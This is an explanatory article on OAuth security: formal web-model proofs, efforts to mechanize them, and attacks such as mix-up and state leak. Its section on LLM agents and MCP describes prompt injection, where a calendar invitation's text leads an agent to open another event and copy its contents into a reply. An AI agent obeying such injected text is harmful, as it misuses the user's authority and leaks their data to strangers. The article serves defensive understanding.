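# Formal web-model proofs for OAuth and what they establish about LLM agents' access to external services

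## How OAuth gives an application or an LLM agent access to an account

OAuth is a protocol that lets a person give an application access to part of their account at another service without sharing the password. The version in general use dates from Hardt's *OAuth 2.0* (2012), an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard. Most "connect your calendar" buttons use it. LLM agents, which are programs in which a large language model decides what to do next, now usually use it too when they access a user's mail, files or appointments.

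*A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0* (Fett, Küsters and Schmitz, 2016) gave the first proof of OAuth's central security properties in a detailed mathematical model of the web, and proofs for related protocols followed. In the 2016 model, an application either follows the protocol or is under the attacker's control. An agent that reads a stranger's text and acts on it doesn't fit neatly into either category.

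Suppose a user wants an assistant to find a free afternoon in a calendar that another company runs. Without OAuth, the user would have to give the assistant the calendar password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft that merges the 2012 standard with later security advice, lists several problems with this. The assistant has to store the password, typically in cleartext. It gets far more access than it needs, and the user can only revoke that access by changing the password, which also cuts off every other application that uses it.

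OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a string that represents a limited permission. It involves four parties. The standards call the user the "resource owner". The assistant is the client, the application that receives access. The authorization server asks the user for consent and issues tokens, and the resource server holds the appointments and accepts the tokens. One company often runs both servers, and Fett and colleagues treat them as a single "identity provider". They call the client the "relying party".

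### The authorization code flow

Before the OAuth flow starts, the client needs an identifier at the authorization server, and the server needs to know the client's redirect URI, the address to which it will send the browser back. Some clients also hold a credential, such as a secret or a private key, and the standards call these confidential clients. An assistant that runs on its vendor's web server can be a confidential client. A desktop assistant that ships the same secret to every customer normally counts as a public client, because any customer can extract the secret.

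1. **Start.** The user clicks "connect calendar". The assistant generates two fresh random values, `state` and a "code verifier", and ties both to this user's browser session. It also computes a hash of the verifier, the "code challenge".
2. **Redirect.** The assistant sends the browser to the authorization server. The web address carries the client's identifier, its redirect URI, the kind of access it wants, `state` and the code challenge. The authorization server compares the redirect URI with the registered one.
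3. **Login and consent.** The user logs in at the authorization server, which asks whether the assistant may read the calendar. The assistant never sees the password.
4. **Return.** If the user agrees, the server creates an authorization code and sends the browser to the redirect URI with the code and the unchanged `state`. In OAuth 2.1 it adds its own identifier, `iss`, which helps a client that deals with several authorization servers to keep them apart.
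5. **Exchange.** The assistant checks `state`. It then contacts the authorization server directly, bypassing the browser, and presents the code, the code verifier and its own credential if it has one. The server checks all of these and returns an access token.
6. **Use.** The assistant attaches the access token to its request to the resource server, which checks the token and returns the appointments.

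The code keeps the access token out of the browser, where web addresses end up in histories and logs and can leak to other sites. A leaked code is much less useful to an attacker than a leaked token because it works only once, and Hardt and colleagues recommend that it expire within ten minutes. The 2012 standard also had an "implicit" mode that delivered the access token through the browser, and a mode in which the user typed the password into the client. OAuth 2.1 drops both but keeps the "client credentials" mode, in which a client obtains a token in its own name with no user present.

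### What each check prevents

The server checks the redirect URI in each request against the registered one, which controls where the code goes. Without this check, an attacker could send the user a link that starts a flow in the assistant's name and sends the code to the attacker's website. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, the IETF's current security advice by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, calls for a character-by-character match, except for port numbers when the address is on the user's own machine. Some servers had matched patterns instead, and a server that interprets a wildcard carelessly can accept an address on an entirely different domain. An exact match keeps the code from reaching a counterfeit assistant, but it doesn't prove which application made the request, because the counterfeit can send the real assistant's identifier and redirect URI.

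`state` protects the client against codes it did not request. Suppose an attacker logs in to their own calendar account and gets the victim's browser to deliver the resulting code to the assistant. Without a `state` check, the assistant would link the victim's session to the attacker's calendar and enter the victim's appointments there. This is a form of cross-site request forgery, in which a third party causes a browser to send a request that its user did not intend. The client can detect the forged return because its `state` value is missing or does not match the victim's session, but Lodderstedt and colleagues report that many clients do not use or check `state` properly.

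The code verifier and its hash make up PKCE, short for Proof Key for Code Exchange. Hardt and colleagues allow one way of computing the challenge:

code_challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(code_verifier))

The verifier has at least 43 characters. An attacker who intercepts the code cannot recover the verifier from the hash, even after reading the challenge in step 2, so the authorization server refuses the exchange. PKCE was originally designed to protect apps on phones and desktops, where other programs on the device may be able to intercept the redirect.

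PKCE also protects web applications against an attack called code injection. An attacker who has stolen a victim's code starts an ordinary session with the genuine client and swaps the stolen code into the response. The client redeems the code, which gives the attacker's session access to the victim's calendar. PKCE stops this because the stolen code is tied to the victim's challenge, while the client sends the verifier from the attacker's session. The same mismatch lets PKCE provide the protection that `state` does. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that an attacker can get around PKCE by altering the challenge in the victim's request and also capturing the code. They call that attack complex, but it is why they still want clients and servers to keep the code from leaking.

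Client authentication, which uses the credential in step 5, ties each code to the client that requested it, so a thief without the credential can't redeem a stolen code at the authorization server. It doesn't stop code injection, because the genuine client redeems the injected code with its own credential. What authentication establishes also depends on how the client got the credential. Hardt and colleagues point out that if a client registered itself automatically, authentication shows only that repeated requests come from the same client instance, not who operates it.

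### Tokens and their limits

In the simplest case, the access token is a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. If one appears in an assistant's log file, anyone who reads the log can use it to read the calendar until it expires. Short lifetimes limit the damage, and the standards include two further restrictions that are easy to confuse.

Token binding, which the standards call sender constraint, ties the token to a key that the client holds. The client must prove that it has the key when it uses the token, so a thief who has only the token cannot use it. One method relies on the client's certificate in the encrypted connection. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) standardized the other, in which the client signs a proof with its private key.

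Audience restriction limits the token to a particular resource server. If the authorization server issues the token for the calendar's resource server, any other resource server must refuse it.

A token can have either property without the other. If the assistant's token has the calendar as its audience but isn't bound to a key, a thief can use it to read the calendar but not the user's mail. If the token is bound to a key but has no audience, a mail server might accept it, though only from the assistant. If an attacker tricks the assistant into sending the token to a counterfeit calendar server, key binding stops the attacker from replaying it, since the key never left the assistant. Audience restriction helps in this case only if the audience is the web address the assistant actually contacted, because the token is then valid for the counterfeit address and the real calendar rejects it.

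Lodderstedt and colleagues add that binding a token to a key fails when the attacker obtains both, as happens with corrupted client software. On a plain reading of the definitions, neither restriction affects a request that the rightful client sends to the right server.

A token's scopes are labels for the kinds of access it gives the client. The authorization server defines them, perhaps one for reading calendars and another for changing them. The client requests scopes, the authorization server may grant fewer, and the resource server enforces the ones granted, so a client with a read-only token can't delete an appointment. But a scope for reading calendars doesn't specify why the client is reading them or which week it needs. Hardt and colleagues recommend limiting tokens to particular resources and actions where possible, and an extension to OAuth lets a client include such details in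 its request.

Access tokens expire, often within an hour or so, and few users want to log in again each time. The authorization server can therefore issue a refresh token alongside the first access token. The client sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, which returns a new access token. Refresh tokens are attractive to thieves because they last longer than access tokens and represent everything the user granted. For public clients, the authorization server must either bind the refresh token to a key or replace it at every use. If the server replaces tokens and a thief and the client both use the same one, one of them presents an outdated copy, and the server cancels the active token. A refresh token also lets an assistant keep reading the calendar overnight, after the user has closed the consent page.

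### What OpenID Connect adds

An access token represents permission and does not tell the client who the user is, so applications that treat it as proof of identity go beyond what OAuth defines. The OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Connect Core 1.0* describes OpenID Connect as "a simple identity layer on top of the OAuth 2.0 protocol". According to *OpenID Connect Authentication Core 1.0* (2013), an early draft, the client requests the scope `openid` and receives an additional ID token with information about the login. An application needs this ID token for a "log in with" button, but still needs the access token to read the user's calendar. The sample ID token in Ory's product manual, *OpenID Connect (OIDC)*, contains the issuer, the user's identifier, an expiry time and an audience, which is the client rather than the resource server for which an access token is meant. It also contains a `nonce`,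 a one-time value from the client's first request. The client checks that the two values match, which ties the ID token to the session that requested it.

### Agents and the Model Context Protocol

An LLM agent runs a language model in a loop. The model receives the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and the results of earlier steps, all as text. It produces either an answer or a tool call, such as a request to list the events between Monday and Friday. Ordinary software around the model, called the agent host, carries out the call and feeds the result back as text.

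The host, not the model, usually runs the OAuth flow and stores the tokens. A hosted assistant stores them on the vendor's server, where the user cannot access them. A desktop assistant stores them on the user's machine, where the user can access them and, on some platforms, the operating system protects them from other applications. In neither case does the model need access to the tokens, because the model determines the content of a request and the host's code adds the token.

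Many hosts connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for tools and data sources. The host contains one MCP client for each MCP server it talks to, and the server offers functions such as "list events". The July 2026 version of MCP's *Authorization* specification maps these parts onto OAuth 2.1. Authorization is optional in MCP, and servers that run locally over standard input and output take their credentials from the environment instead.

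| Part of the deployment | OAuth role | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Resource owner | The person with the appointments |
| Host | No separate role; it contains the MCP clients | The assistant application |
| MCP client | Client | The assistant's connection to the calendar |
| MCP server | Resource server | The server that offers "list events" |
| Authorization server | Authorization server | The login and consent server |

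An MCP server may have to call another company's calendar API. It then acts as a resource server for the assistant and as a client of the other company, which it calls with a second token.

In *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, Dissanayaka (2026) describes a similar case, where a desktop assistant fetches a slide deck from a company file store, and stresses that the user and the client are distinct. In older applications, the person who clicks "approve" and the program that makes the call seem like one actor. The difference is clearer with an agent, because OAuth records the user's consent once, but the agent may act hundreds of calls later in ways the user did not foresee.

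Some of those calls return text written by outsiders. For example, other people can send calendar invitations and write the descriptions. When the agent lists the week's events, the model receives those descriptions in the same stream of text as the user's request, and it may follow a sentence in one of them as if it were an instruction. This is called prompt injection. An attacker needs only a way to get text in front of the agent and does not need a token or password.

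"Confused deputy" is an older security term for a program that uses one party's authority on an object that another party named, without checking that the authority and the object belong together. Dissanayaka applies the term to servers. If an MCP server passes the assistant's token on to another service, or uses its own wider access for a caller who lacks it, it acts with authority that does not match the request. Audience restriction and a separate token for each connection address the first of these mistakes, because they let a server detect a token that was meant for a different server. The agent can also be the deputy. If an invitation's text leads it to open a different event and copy the contents into a reply, it uses the user's authority on an object that a stranger chose. The resource server then receives an unexpired token from the client to which the authorization server issued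 it, and if the scope covers the action, OAuth gives the resource server no reason to refuse.

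## How the web model represents browsers, servers and attackers

The 2016 OAuth proof uses a general model of the web that is not specific to OAuth. Fett, Küsters and Schmitz published the first version in *An Expressive Model for the Web Infrastructure* (2014) and later collected their extensions in a reference text, *The Web Infrastructure Model (WIM)*. The 2016 paper calls it the FKS model, after their initials. The model follows published standards such as HTTP/1.1 and HTML5. To analyze a protocol, researchers add descriptions of its servers and web pages, then state the security properties and try to prove them.

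The WIM is a Dolev-Yao model, so it treats messages as symbolic expressions rather than strings of bits. The attacker can read, build and send any message derivable from what it knows, but cannot break the cryptography. Most of the work in a proof goes into showing that the attacker cannot derive some secret.

### Messages as terms

The model's word for such an expression is "term". As an example, Fett and colleagues take a request for the page `/s` at example.com, with a parameter `p` set to 1:

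`r = ⟨HTTPReq, n1, GET, example.com, /s, ⟨⟨p, 1⟩⟩, ⟨⟩, ⟨⟩⟩`

Angle brackets enclose a sequence. `HTTPReq` marks the message as a request. `n1` is a nonce, which in this model is any fresh value that nobody can guess. The response repeats the nonce so that the browser can match it to the request. The method, domain, path and list of parameters follow. The headers and body are empty here.

Anyone who receives `r` can read all of it. To send it over HTTPS, the browser generates a fresh key k′ for the response and encrypts both with the server's public key:

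`enc_a(⟨r, k′⟩, pub(k_example.com))`

Here `k_example.com` is the server's private key and `pub(...)` is the matching public key. `enc_a` is only a symbol, with no encryption algorithm behind it. Its meaning comes from the equational theory, a short list of equations that define what a party can do with each kind of term. The equation for this kind of decryption is:

`dec_a(enc_a(x, pub(y)), y) = x`

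The letters x and y stand for any terms. Putting `⟨r, k′⟩` in place of x and `k_example.com` in place of y gives:

`dec_a(enc_a(⟨r, k′⟩, pub(k_example.com)), k_example.com) ≡ ⟨r, k′⟩`

The sign ≡ means the two terms are equal under the equations. The server now has the request and k′, and encrypts its response with k′. An attacker that captures the encrypted request can store it, forward it or send it twice. It can also encrypt its own request, because it knows the public key. But no equation removes `enc_a` without the private key, so the attacker can't read `r`, extract k′ or change one parameter inside the message.

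The rest of the theory is just as brief. These are some of its other equations:

| Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `dec_s(enc_s(x, y), y) = x` | The key that encrypted a response also decrypts it |
| `checksig(sig(x, y), pub(y)) = ⊤` | Anyone with the public key can verify a signature |
| `extractmsg(sig(x, y)) = x` | Anyone can read a signed message, because signing doesn't hide it |
| `πi(⟨x1, ..., xn⟩) = xi` | Anyone can take a sequence apart |

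The theory includes a hash function but no equation for it. An attacker can therefore hash anything it knows but cannot recover an input from its hash. These definitions suggest that a PKCE challenge would not reveal its verifier in the model.

### Processes, events and runs

Browsers, servers and attackers are all processes. A process has a set of network addresses, a set of possible states, an initial state, and a relation that determines, from the current state and an incoming message, which new state it may enter and which messages, if any, it may send. The new state and outgoing messages must be derivable from the current state and the incoming message, so even an honest server can't send a key that it never had.

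Messages travel inside events of the form ⟨a, f, m⟩, where a is the receiver's address, f the sender's address and m the message. Undelivered events wait in a pool. The system's configuration (S, E, N) consists of the state of every process, the waiting events and the unused nonces. Each step takes any event from the pool, delivers it to a process that listens at the receiver's address, and updates S, E and N. A run is a sequence of configurations linked by such steps.

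The choice of event is non-deterministic, so the model allows every choice and gives none a probability. A message may overtake an earlier one or never arrive. Since a process acts only when it receives a message, the pool also contains an endless supply of empty trigger messages. These let a process act without input from another process, as when a client requests a token in its own name.

### The browser and its user

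The browser is the most detailed part of the model. Its state contains a tree of windows, and each window has a history of documents, one of which is active. A document is a loaded page and can contain further windows, the way a real page contains embedded frames. The browser also stores cookies, two kinds of web storage, the user's passwords and a list of unanswered requests.

To load a page, the browser first asks a DNS server for the domain's address. When the reply arrives, it encrypts the request with the domain's public key, which is stored in the browser's state, and sends it to that address. It ignores any response that doesn't match a request in its list. A matching response contains either a new document or a redirect. If the redirect has status code 307, the browser resends the body of its original request to the new address, but if the code is 303, it drops the body. One of the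 four attacks on OAuth depends on this difference. The model also covers several headers, including the `Origin` header, which identifies the site whose page caused a request.

Each document has a script, which represents everything on the page, including any JavaScript loaded from elsewhere. When the browser runs a script, it passes in a limited view of its own state, such as the cookies that this domain's scripts may read and the storage for this origin. An origin is a domain plus the choice of HTTP or HTTPS. The script returns a command, such as to follow a link, submit a form or send a message to another window. The browser then applies the web's security rules, which, for example, prevent a script from replacing the content of a document from another origin. An honest script behaves as the protocol's designers intended, while the "attacker script" on a malicious page can return any command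 derivable from its input.

The user has no process of their own. In the reference text, Fett and colleagues make the user part of the browser, with one user for each browser. A browser that receives a trigger message chooses non-deterministically among four actions:

- running the script of some open document
- visiting an address, as if the user had typed it
- reloading a window
- moving a window backward or forward in its history

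The model treats a user's clicks and typing within a page as part of the page's script. The command to follow a link covers both a user clicking it and the page navigating by itself, and the command to submit a form also covers a user filling it out.

In some runs, the user from the previous section, who wants to connect a calendar to an assistant, completes the flow. In others, the user opens a second window halfway through, starts the same flow with another authorization server, then returns to the first login page and submits it again. A proof about all runs covers every order of clicks, however unreasonable, so it needs no assumptions about how attentive users are.

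The model restricts the user in two ways. First, the browser stores each password with an origin and gives it only to scripts from that origin. Fett and colleagues describe this as a user who is "at least cautious about at which origin she enters passwords". An honest user therefore never types the calendar password into a look-alike website, so the model doesn't cover ordinary phishing. Second, an address typed by the user can't contain a nonce, which keeps the user from typing in a secret by chance.

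### Attackers and corruption

An attacker process records every message it receives and may output any finite sequence of events it can derive from them. The model does not need to specify the attacker's strategy, because the attacker's possible behavior includes everything any Dolev-Yao process could do.

Web attackers, which represent people who run malicious websites, can send messages to anyone but receive only those sent to their own addresses. A network attacker can also receive messages meant for others and forge the sender's address. The model also covers a network attacker that blocks messages, since any event may stay in the pool forever. One network attacker can do everything that any number of web attackers could do together.

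When a system contains a network attacker, the modelers usually also make it everyone's DNS server. If a browser asks for the address of example.com, the attacker can reply with its own address and receive the browser's HTTPS request. The attacker can't decrypt the request, because the browser encrypted it with the public key that its own state lists for example.com. The attacker could read a request sent over plain HTTP. A wrongly issued certificate seems to have no counterpart in the model, because an honest browser starts with the right keys.

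An attacker can also take over an honest process by sending it a special "corrupt" message. The process then becomes an attacker and keeps its state, including any passwords, cookies and keys. In the 2016 analysis, this can happen to any browser, client or authorization server at any time. The attacker starts with no user accounts at honest servers and gets them by corrupting browsers, which gives it those users' passwords. This represents an attacker who has accounts like anyone else.

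In a second, milder form of browser corruption, called "close-corruption", the attacker takes over the browser after the user has closed every window, as might happen on a shared computer in a hotel lobby. The attacker gets only what the browser kept after closing.

Clients have no such intermediate form of corruption. An attacker who corrupts a client gets its entire state, so, on a plain reading, the model is a poor fit for an agent steered by a stranger's text.

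### A small proof, step by step

The HTTPS example shows how an argument in the model works. If an honest browser sends the encrypted request above, and neither the browser nor the server at example.com becomes corrupt, then the attacker never learns k′. This claim follows directly from the definitions.

1. The browser took k′ from the unused nonces, so no other process has it at this point.
2. The browser puts k′ in two places. One is its list of pending requests, which scripts can't see, and the other is the encrypted message.
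3. The attacker may capture that message, but the only equation that opens it requires `k_example.com`. The proof must therefore show that the server never reveals this key. Only the server has it at the start, and someone has to go through every rule by which the server sends a message and check that the key doesn't get out.
4. The server decrypts the request and obtains k′. If it uses k′ only to encrypt its response, the attacker still can't get it, since no equation extracts a key from a message encrypted with it.
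5. The only remaining way to obtain k′ is to corrupt one of the two parties, and the claim excludes that.

The third step takes the most work. An OAuth authorization code passes through the authorization server, a redirect, the browser and the client, so a proof has to check the rules of each, along with every script that might see the code. Fett's doctoral thesis, *An Expressive Formal Model of the Web Infrastructure* (2018), defines the full model in an appendix of about thirty pages, and the OAuth proof takes up another twenty or so.

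### What a theorem covers

A security theorem in the WIM covers every run of every system of a certain form. The OAuth systems can have any finite number of browsers, clients and authorization servers. Under one part of the OAuth theorem, the attacker obtains a user's data only in runs where, roughly, the user's browser or the authorization server is corrupt. A property that holds against web attackers may fail against a network attacker.

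The theorem applies to a real service only as far as the service behaves like its model. An honest client in the model follows its rules without mistakes, so the proof does not cover a real client whose programmer forgot to compare the `state` value.

In the reference text, Fett and colleagues list several things the model omits. It has no details of programming languages and no byte-level attacks, such as buffer overflows. It treats cryptography and TLS, the protocol that encrypts HTTPS connections, as ideal. It also leaves out the user interface, so it may miss clickjacking, in which a malicious page tricks the user into clicking on something hidden. The model does cover the outcome of a buffer overflow that gives an attacker control of a browser, because it includes corrupted browsers. But theorems typically make an exception for corrupted browsers, so they guarantee little to the users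 of those browsers.

Some simplifications do not weaken the result. For example, the model omits the newer technologies that protect DNS replies. This makes the attacker stronger, so a protocol that is secure in the model remains secure when those protections are added. Leaving out clickjacking makes the modeled attacker weaker than real ones, who can use it. When comparing a theorem with a real system, it helps to check whether each omission makes the modeled attacker stronger or weaker.

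Küsters (2025), in *Modeling the Web to Secure the Web*, says that the model could in principle be extended to cover the missing aspects, but that this would make it more complex. In step 3 of the small proof, for example, every new browser feature adds rules that someone has to check.

### Simpler models and automated provers

Earlier researchers kept their web models small enough for software to analyze. Akhawe et al. and Kerschbaum each used Alloy, a tool that searches a finite number of states. Such a search can find an attack, but it can't rule out one that needs more participants or steps than the search covers.

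In *WebSpi*, Bansal et al. wrote a library of models of users, browsers and web servers for ProVerif, an automated prover for security protocols. A designer could use it to test combinations of security mechanisms against different attackers until a design met its goals. Using their OAuth models, they found previously unknown attacks on websites including Facebook, Yahoo and Twitter.

Bansal and colleagues' analysis of OAuth was mainly meant to find attacks, and its positive results are limited. According to Fett and colleagues, the model covers only two of OAuth's four modes, allows scripts and servers to add cookies but never to change or delete them, and has no precise treatment of windows. The proofs also assume that each client uses a single identity provider and that all identity providers are honest. These two assumptions exclude mix-up attacks, in which a client deals with several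 authorization servers and one of them is malicious.

ProVerif and a similar tool, Tamarin, are now the standard choices for this kind of work. Islam, Islam and colleagues (2026) compare them in *Understanding the Usability of Cryptographic Verification Tools*. ProVerif translates a protocol into an abstraction so that it can reason automatically about an unlimited number of sessions, but users have trouble with protocols whose participants keep changing state. Tamarin handles changing state better and can produce either a proof or a concrete attack, but its search may never finish, and users often have to supply intermediate results by hand. Both tools have had successes; Tamarin, for instance, helped uncover a flaw in an early draft of TLS 1.3.

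Browsers are hard to model in such tools because nearly everything in them changes, including cookies, windows, documents and pending requests. Küsters argues against leaving most of this out and analyzing OAuth as an ordinary exchange of cryptographic messages. OAuth itself depends on redirects, cookies and headers, and an attacker can also use browser features that aren't part of the protocol. For example, the 2016 analysis found a leak through the `Referer` header, which tells a website which page the user came from. A model without that header can't represent the attack, so even a machine-checked proof would miss it.

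The argument for tools is that a hand proof of this length can contain a wrong step that its authors and reviewers all miss, and a change to the protocol means rereading the whole proof. In *Formal Analysis of Web Security* (2018), Bhargavan, Bichhawat and colleagues, including all three WIM authors, described their pen-and-paper model as comprehensive and "not constrained by tools", but wrote that a mechanized model would allow automation and testing and could run as a program.

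Mechanizing the proofs would let a proof checker verify their steps, but not whether the model matches the real protocol. Islam and colleagues surveyed 16 experienced users of these tools, who said that ensuring this match was one of their most persistent difficulties. The sample is small, but the problem applies to hand proofs and machine-checked proofs alike.

### Efforts to mechanize the model

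A machine-checked version of the WIM has long been a goal, and the German Research Foundation (DFG) funded a project to develop one from 2015 to 2020. The DFG's final report, *A Mechanized Rich Model of the Web Infrastructure*, describes "first steps" towards mechanization and a new tool called DY*.

DY* is a Dolev-Yao model written in F*, a programming language designed for proving programs correct. The user writes a protocol as a program and states an invariant, a condition that must hold at every point of a run. The user then proves that each function preserves the invariant and that the invariant implies the security property. This is the same kind of reasoning as in the small proof above, but F* automates part of it and checks that the proof covers every rule.

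DY\* has worked well for cryptographic protocols. Bhargavan, Bichhawat and colleagues (2021) point out in *DY\** that earlier automated proofs for the messaging protocol Signal covered only three rounds of messages, while theirs covers any number. The group also analyzed ACME, the protocol websites use to obtain certificates automatically. The analysis takes 16,000 lines of code, and its model of an ACME client can communicate with a real server.

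None of this includes a browser. In July 2025, Küsters listed a library for HTTP requests as near-term work on DY*, and a generic web server and browser, under the name WIM*, as long-term work. A year later, the group's own page, University of Stuttgart's *The Web Infrastructure Model (WIM)*, still listed the mechanized model under "Future Work". One benefit listed there is that proofs about OAuth could be reused for OpenID Connect. There may be more progress than that page suggests, since the university's list of publications by Ralf Küsters includes two doctoral theses on mechanized proofs for web protocols, one by Tim Würtele from 2025 and another from 2026.

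Veronese, Farinier and colleagues (2022) built WebSpec, which has a detailed browser model in the proof assistant Coq. WebSpec can search for flaws automatically and supports machine-checked proofs, but it covers the browser's own security mechanisms, not login protocols. *LeanDY* (2026) brings symbolic protocol proofs to the proof assistant Lean. The paper also describes a later version of DY* in which users write out more of each proof and rely less on automation.

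## The 2016 proof for OAuth 2.0 and the four attacks it uncovered

The OAuth analysis first appeared online in January 2016, and Fett and colleagues presented it that October at CCS, a major academic conference on computer security. It covers all four modes of the 2012 standard: authorization code, implicit, client credentials, and the mode in which the user types a password into the client. In the model, clients and servers can run several modes at once, and the attacker can control some of these clients and servers.

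The OAuth 2.0 standard leaves many choices to implementers, and attackers had already exploited the bad ones. A proof that allowed those choices would have failed on well-known mistakes, so Fett and colleagues modeled a deployment that follows the security advice of the time. They still found four new attacks while working on the proof. They added a fix for each to the model and proved the fixed version secure. The OAuth and OpenID Connect working groups, which maintain the two protocols, confirmed the attacks.

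### The 307 redirect attack

This attack gives a malicious client the user's password, which OAuth is supposed to keep from clients. It works if the authorization server responds to the login form submission by redirecting the browser to the client with HTTP status code 307. That code makes the browser resend the body of the request, which contains the username and password, to the client.

The 2012 standard uses status code 302 in its examples but allows any other redirect method that browsers support, so a programmer who picked 307 was following the standard. The attacker needs only a registered client and a user who tries to connect it.

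Fett and colleagues confirmed the attack on mod_auth_openidc, a module that turns the Apache web server into an OpenID Connect client. Their fix allows only status code 303, because the HTTP standard unambiguously requires browsers to drop the body in that case. Lodderstedt and colleagues now forbid 307 for any redirect that may follow a password submission and recommend 303. They add that browsers are also allowed to keep the body after a 302, although most do so only after a 307.

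### The mix-up attack

The mix-up attack had the largest effect on later standards. Suppose the calendar assistant supports two authorization servers, one honest and one run by an attacker. The assistant uses the same redirect URI for both and stores the user's choice of server in the browser session. In the original version of the attack, the attacker can also tamper with the first exchange between the browser and the assistant, for example on a shared wireless network.

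1. The user chooses the honest server. The attacker intercepts the browser's request and changes the choice to the attacker's server.
2. The assistant records the attacker's server in the session, creates a `state` value, and replies with a redirect to the attacker's server.
3. The attacker changes this reply so that the browser goes to the honest server instead. The attacker also replaces the client identifier with the one that the assistant has at the honest server, which isn't secret.
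4. The user sees the login page they expected, logs in and consents. From here on, HTTPS protects the exchange and the attacker can't read it.
5. The honest server creates an authorization code and sends the browser back to the assistant with the code and `state`. The `state` check succeeds, because the value really does belong to this session.
6. The assistant looks up the session, finds the attacker's server, and sends it the code in order to get an access token.

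The attacker now has a valid code for the user's account at the honest server. The attacker can exchange the code for a token directly if the assistant is a public client there, or use it through code injection if the assistant is a confidential client. In the implicit mode, the assistant sends the attacker an access token instead of a code. On a plain reading of the protocol, PKCE doesn't help a public client here, because the assistant sends the attacker the code verifier along with the code.

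The weakness is that the redirect in step 5 doesn't indicate which server issued the code, so the assistant relies on its own record, which is wrong. The attack breaks no encryption, and the user, the assistant and the honest server all follow the rules.

Fett and colleagues considered it realistic for an attacker to tamper with the first request. At that point the user has only picked a server from a list, so neither users nor developers have an obvious reason to encrypt the request. Browsers of the time also tried an unencrypted connection first when a user typed in an address. A site could reliably prevent this only by getting onto a list of HTTPS-only sites built into browsers. They write that with their fix, OAuth is secure even if the first request is unencrypted.

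The attack also has a version that any web attacker can carry out, without control over the network. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe this version as the basic case. The user deliberately chooses the attacker's server, which immediately redirects the browser to the honest one. An attentive user might notice the wrong login page, but people are used to being sent through several pages during a login.

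An attacker also has to control one of the client's authorization servers. In *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Issuer Identification*, Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett (2022) mention that the attacker could compromise a server the client already supports or add a new one through automatic registration. A client that uses only one authorization server is safe from mix-up attacks, but it becomes vulnerable when its developers add a second.

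Fett and colleagues confirmed the attack on mod_auth_openidc and on pyoidc, a Python library for OpenID Connect. Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett also credit a 2015 paper on OpenID Connect by Mainka, Mladenov and Schwenk with finding attacks of this kind, and researchers were still finding new variants in 2025.

### Why naming the issuer stops it

The fix is for the authorization server to include its identifier in the redirect, so in step 5 the honest server returns it along with the code and `state`. The assistant compares this identifier with that of the server recorded in the session. The two don't match, so the assistant stops before step 6 and the code never reaches the attacker.

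The identifier isn't signed. Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett explain that a signature wouldn't help against the mix-up attack, because an attacker who could alter the identifier in the redirect could also read the code next to it and wouldn't need a mix-up.

Clients must not let two authorization servers share an issuer identifier, because an attacker's server could try to register under the honest server's identifier. Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that checking the address of the login page isn't enough, because a malicious server can list the honest server's login page as its own while giving a different address for exchanging codes. The client would then send the browser to the honest login page without any tampering, and the login addresses would match. Comparing issuer identifiers would still reveal the mismatch, because an issuer identifier stands for the whole set of addresses that belong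 together.

The OAuth working group invited Fett and colleagues to present their findings and began drafting a standard. Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett published the final version as RFC 9207 in March 2022. It defines the `iss` parameter, whose value is an HTTPS address that identifies the server. The server must send this parameter in every authorization response, including error messages. The client must compare the value character by character with the one it expects and reject the response if they differ. A server that publishes its settings in a metadata file also states there that it supports `iss`, so clients know when a missing value is suspicious.

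Not every server sends `iss`, and RFC 9207 lets each client accept or reject responses from servers that don't. On a plain reading of these rules, users of the honest server are protected only if that server sends the parameter. If it doesn't, the assistant receives a response with no issuer and treats it as coming from the attacker's server. The attacker's server can declare that it doesn't support `iss` either, so the missing parameter doesn't reveal the attack.

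Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett cite the 2016 paper as a formal proof that the parameter works. The client in the 2016 model checks both the issuer and a client identifier in the redirect, while RFC 9207 requires only the issuer. The step of the proof that shows the authorization code is protected uses the issuer, so checking the issuer alone seems to be enough for that step.

Since 2025, the IETF's security advice has required every client that can use more than one authorization server to defend against mix-up attacks. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend `iss` or an equivalent, such as an ID token in the redirect that names its issuer. The Model Context Protocol has also adopted the issuer check. As a fallback, a client can use a different redirect URI for each server and check that the response arrives at the one assigned to the chosen server. Lodderstedt and colleagues accept this only when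 nothing better is available, because an attacker may be able to register a new client at the honest server with the redirect URI that the real client assigned to the attacker's server.

### Two attacks on session integrity

The other two attacks connect the user's session to the attacker's account. The attacker doesn't get any of the user's data directly, but the assistant might then write the user's appointments into the attacker's calendar. The `state` value is meant to prevent this.

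In the **state leak attack**, the attacker learns the `state` value. After the login, the browser loads a page from the assistant at an address that contains the code and `state`. If this page contains an image from the attacker's website, or a link to it that the user clicks, the browser's request to that website may include the full address in its `Referer` header. The code is probably useless by then, because the assistant has already redeemed it. But the standard didn't limit `state` to a single use, so the attacker can send the browser back to the assistant's redirect URI with the leaked `state` and a code for the attacker's own account, and the assistant accepts both.

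Researchers already knew that codes could leak through this header, but according to Fett and colleagues, nobody had reported using it to steal `state`. They confirmed the attack on Facebook's software kit for PHP, which websites used to add Facebook login.

They proposed two fixes: clients should accept each `state` value only once, and both clients and authorization servers should set a referrer policy, which tells the browser to shorten or omit the `Referer` header. In the model, the header contains at most the page's origin. The second fix is needed because the authorization server's login page can leak `state` in the same way. Lodderstedt and colleagues point out that a single-use rule doesn't help there, since the client hasn't yet received the value and can't have marked it as used. They also advise against putting external links or content on these pages.

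The **naïve session integrity attack** affects clients that don't record which authorization server the user chose. They give each server its own redirect URI, perhaps one ending in `/honest` and one ending in `/other`, and infer which server sent a response from the URI where it arrives. Fett and colleagues call this "naïve user intention tracking".

The attacker first logs in to their own account at the honest server and keeps the resulting code. When a user chooses the attacker's server, the assistant sends the browser there with a fresh `state`. The attacker's server redirects the browser to the address ending in `/honest`, with the user's valid `state` and the attacker's code. The assistant checks `state`, treats the response as the honest server's because of the address, and redeems the code there. The user is now connected to the attacker's account at the honest server, which the user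 never chose. Fett and colleagues confirmed the attack on nytimes.com.

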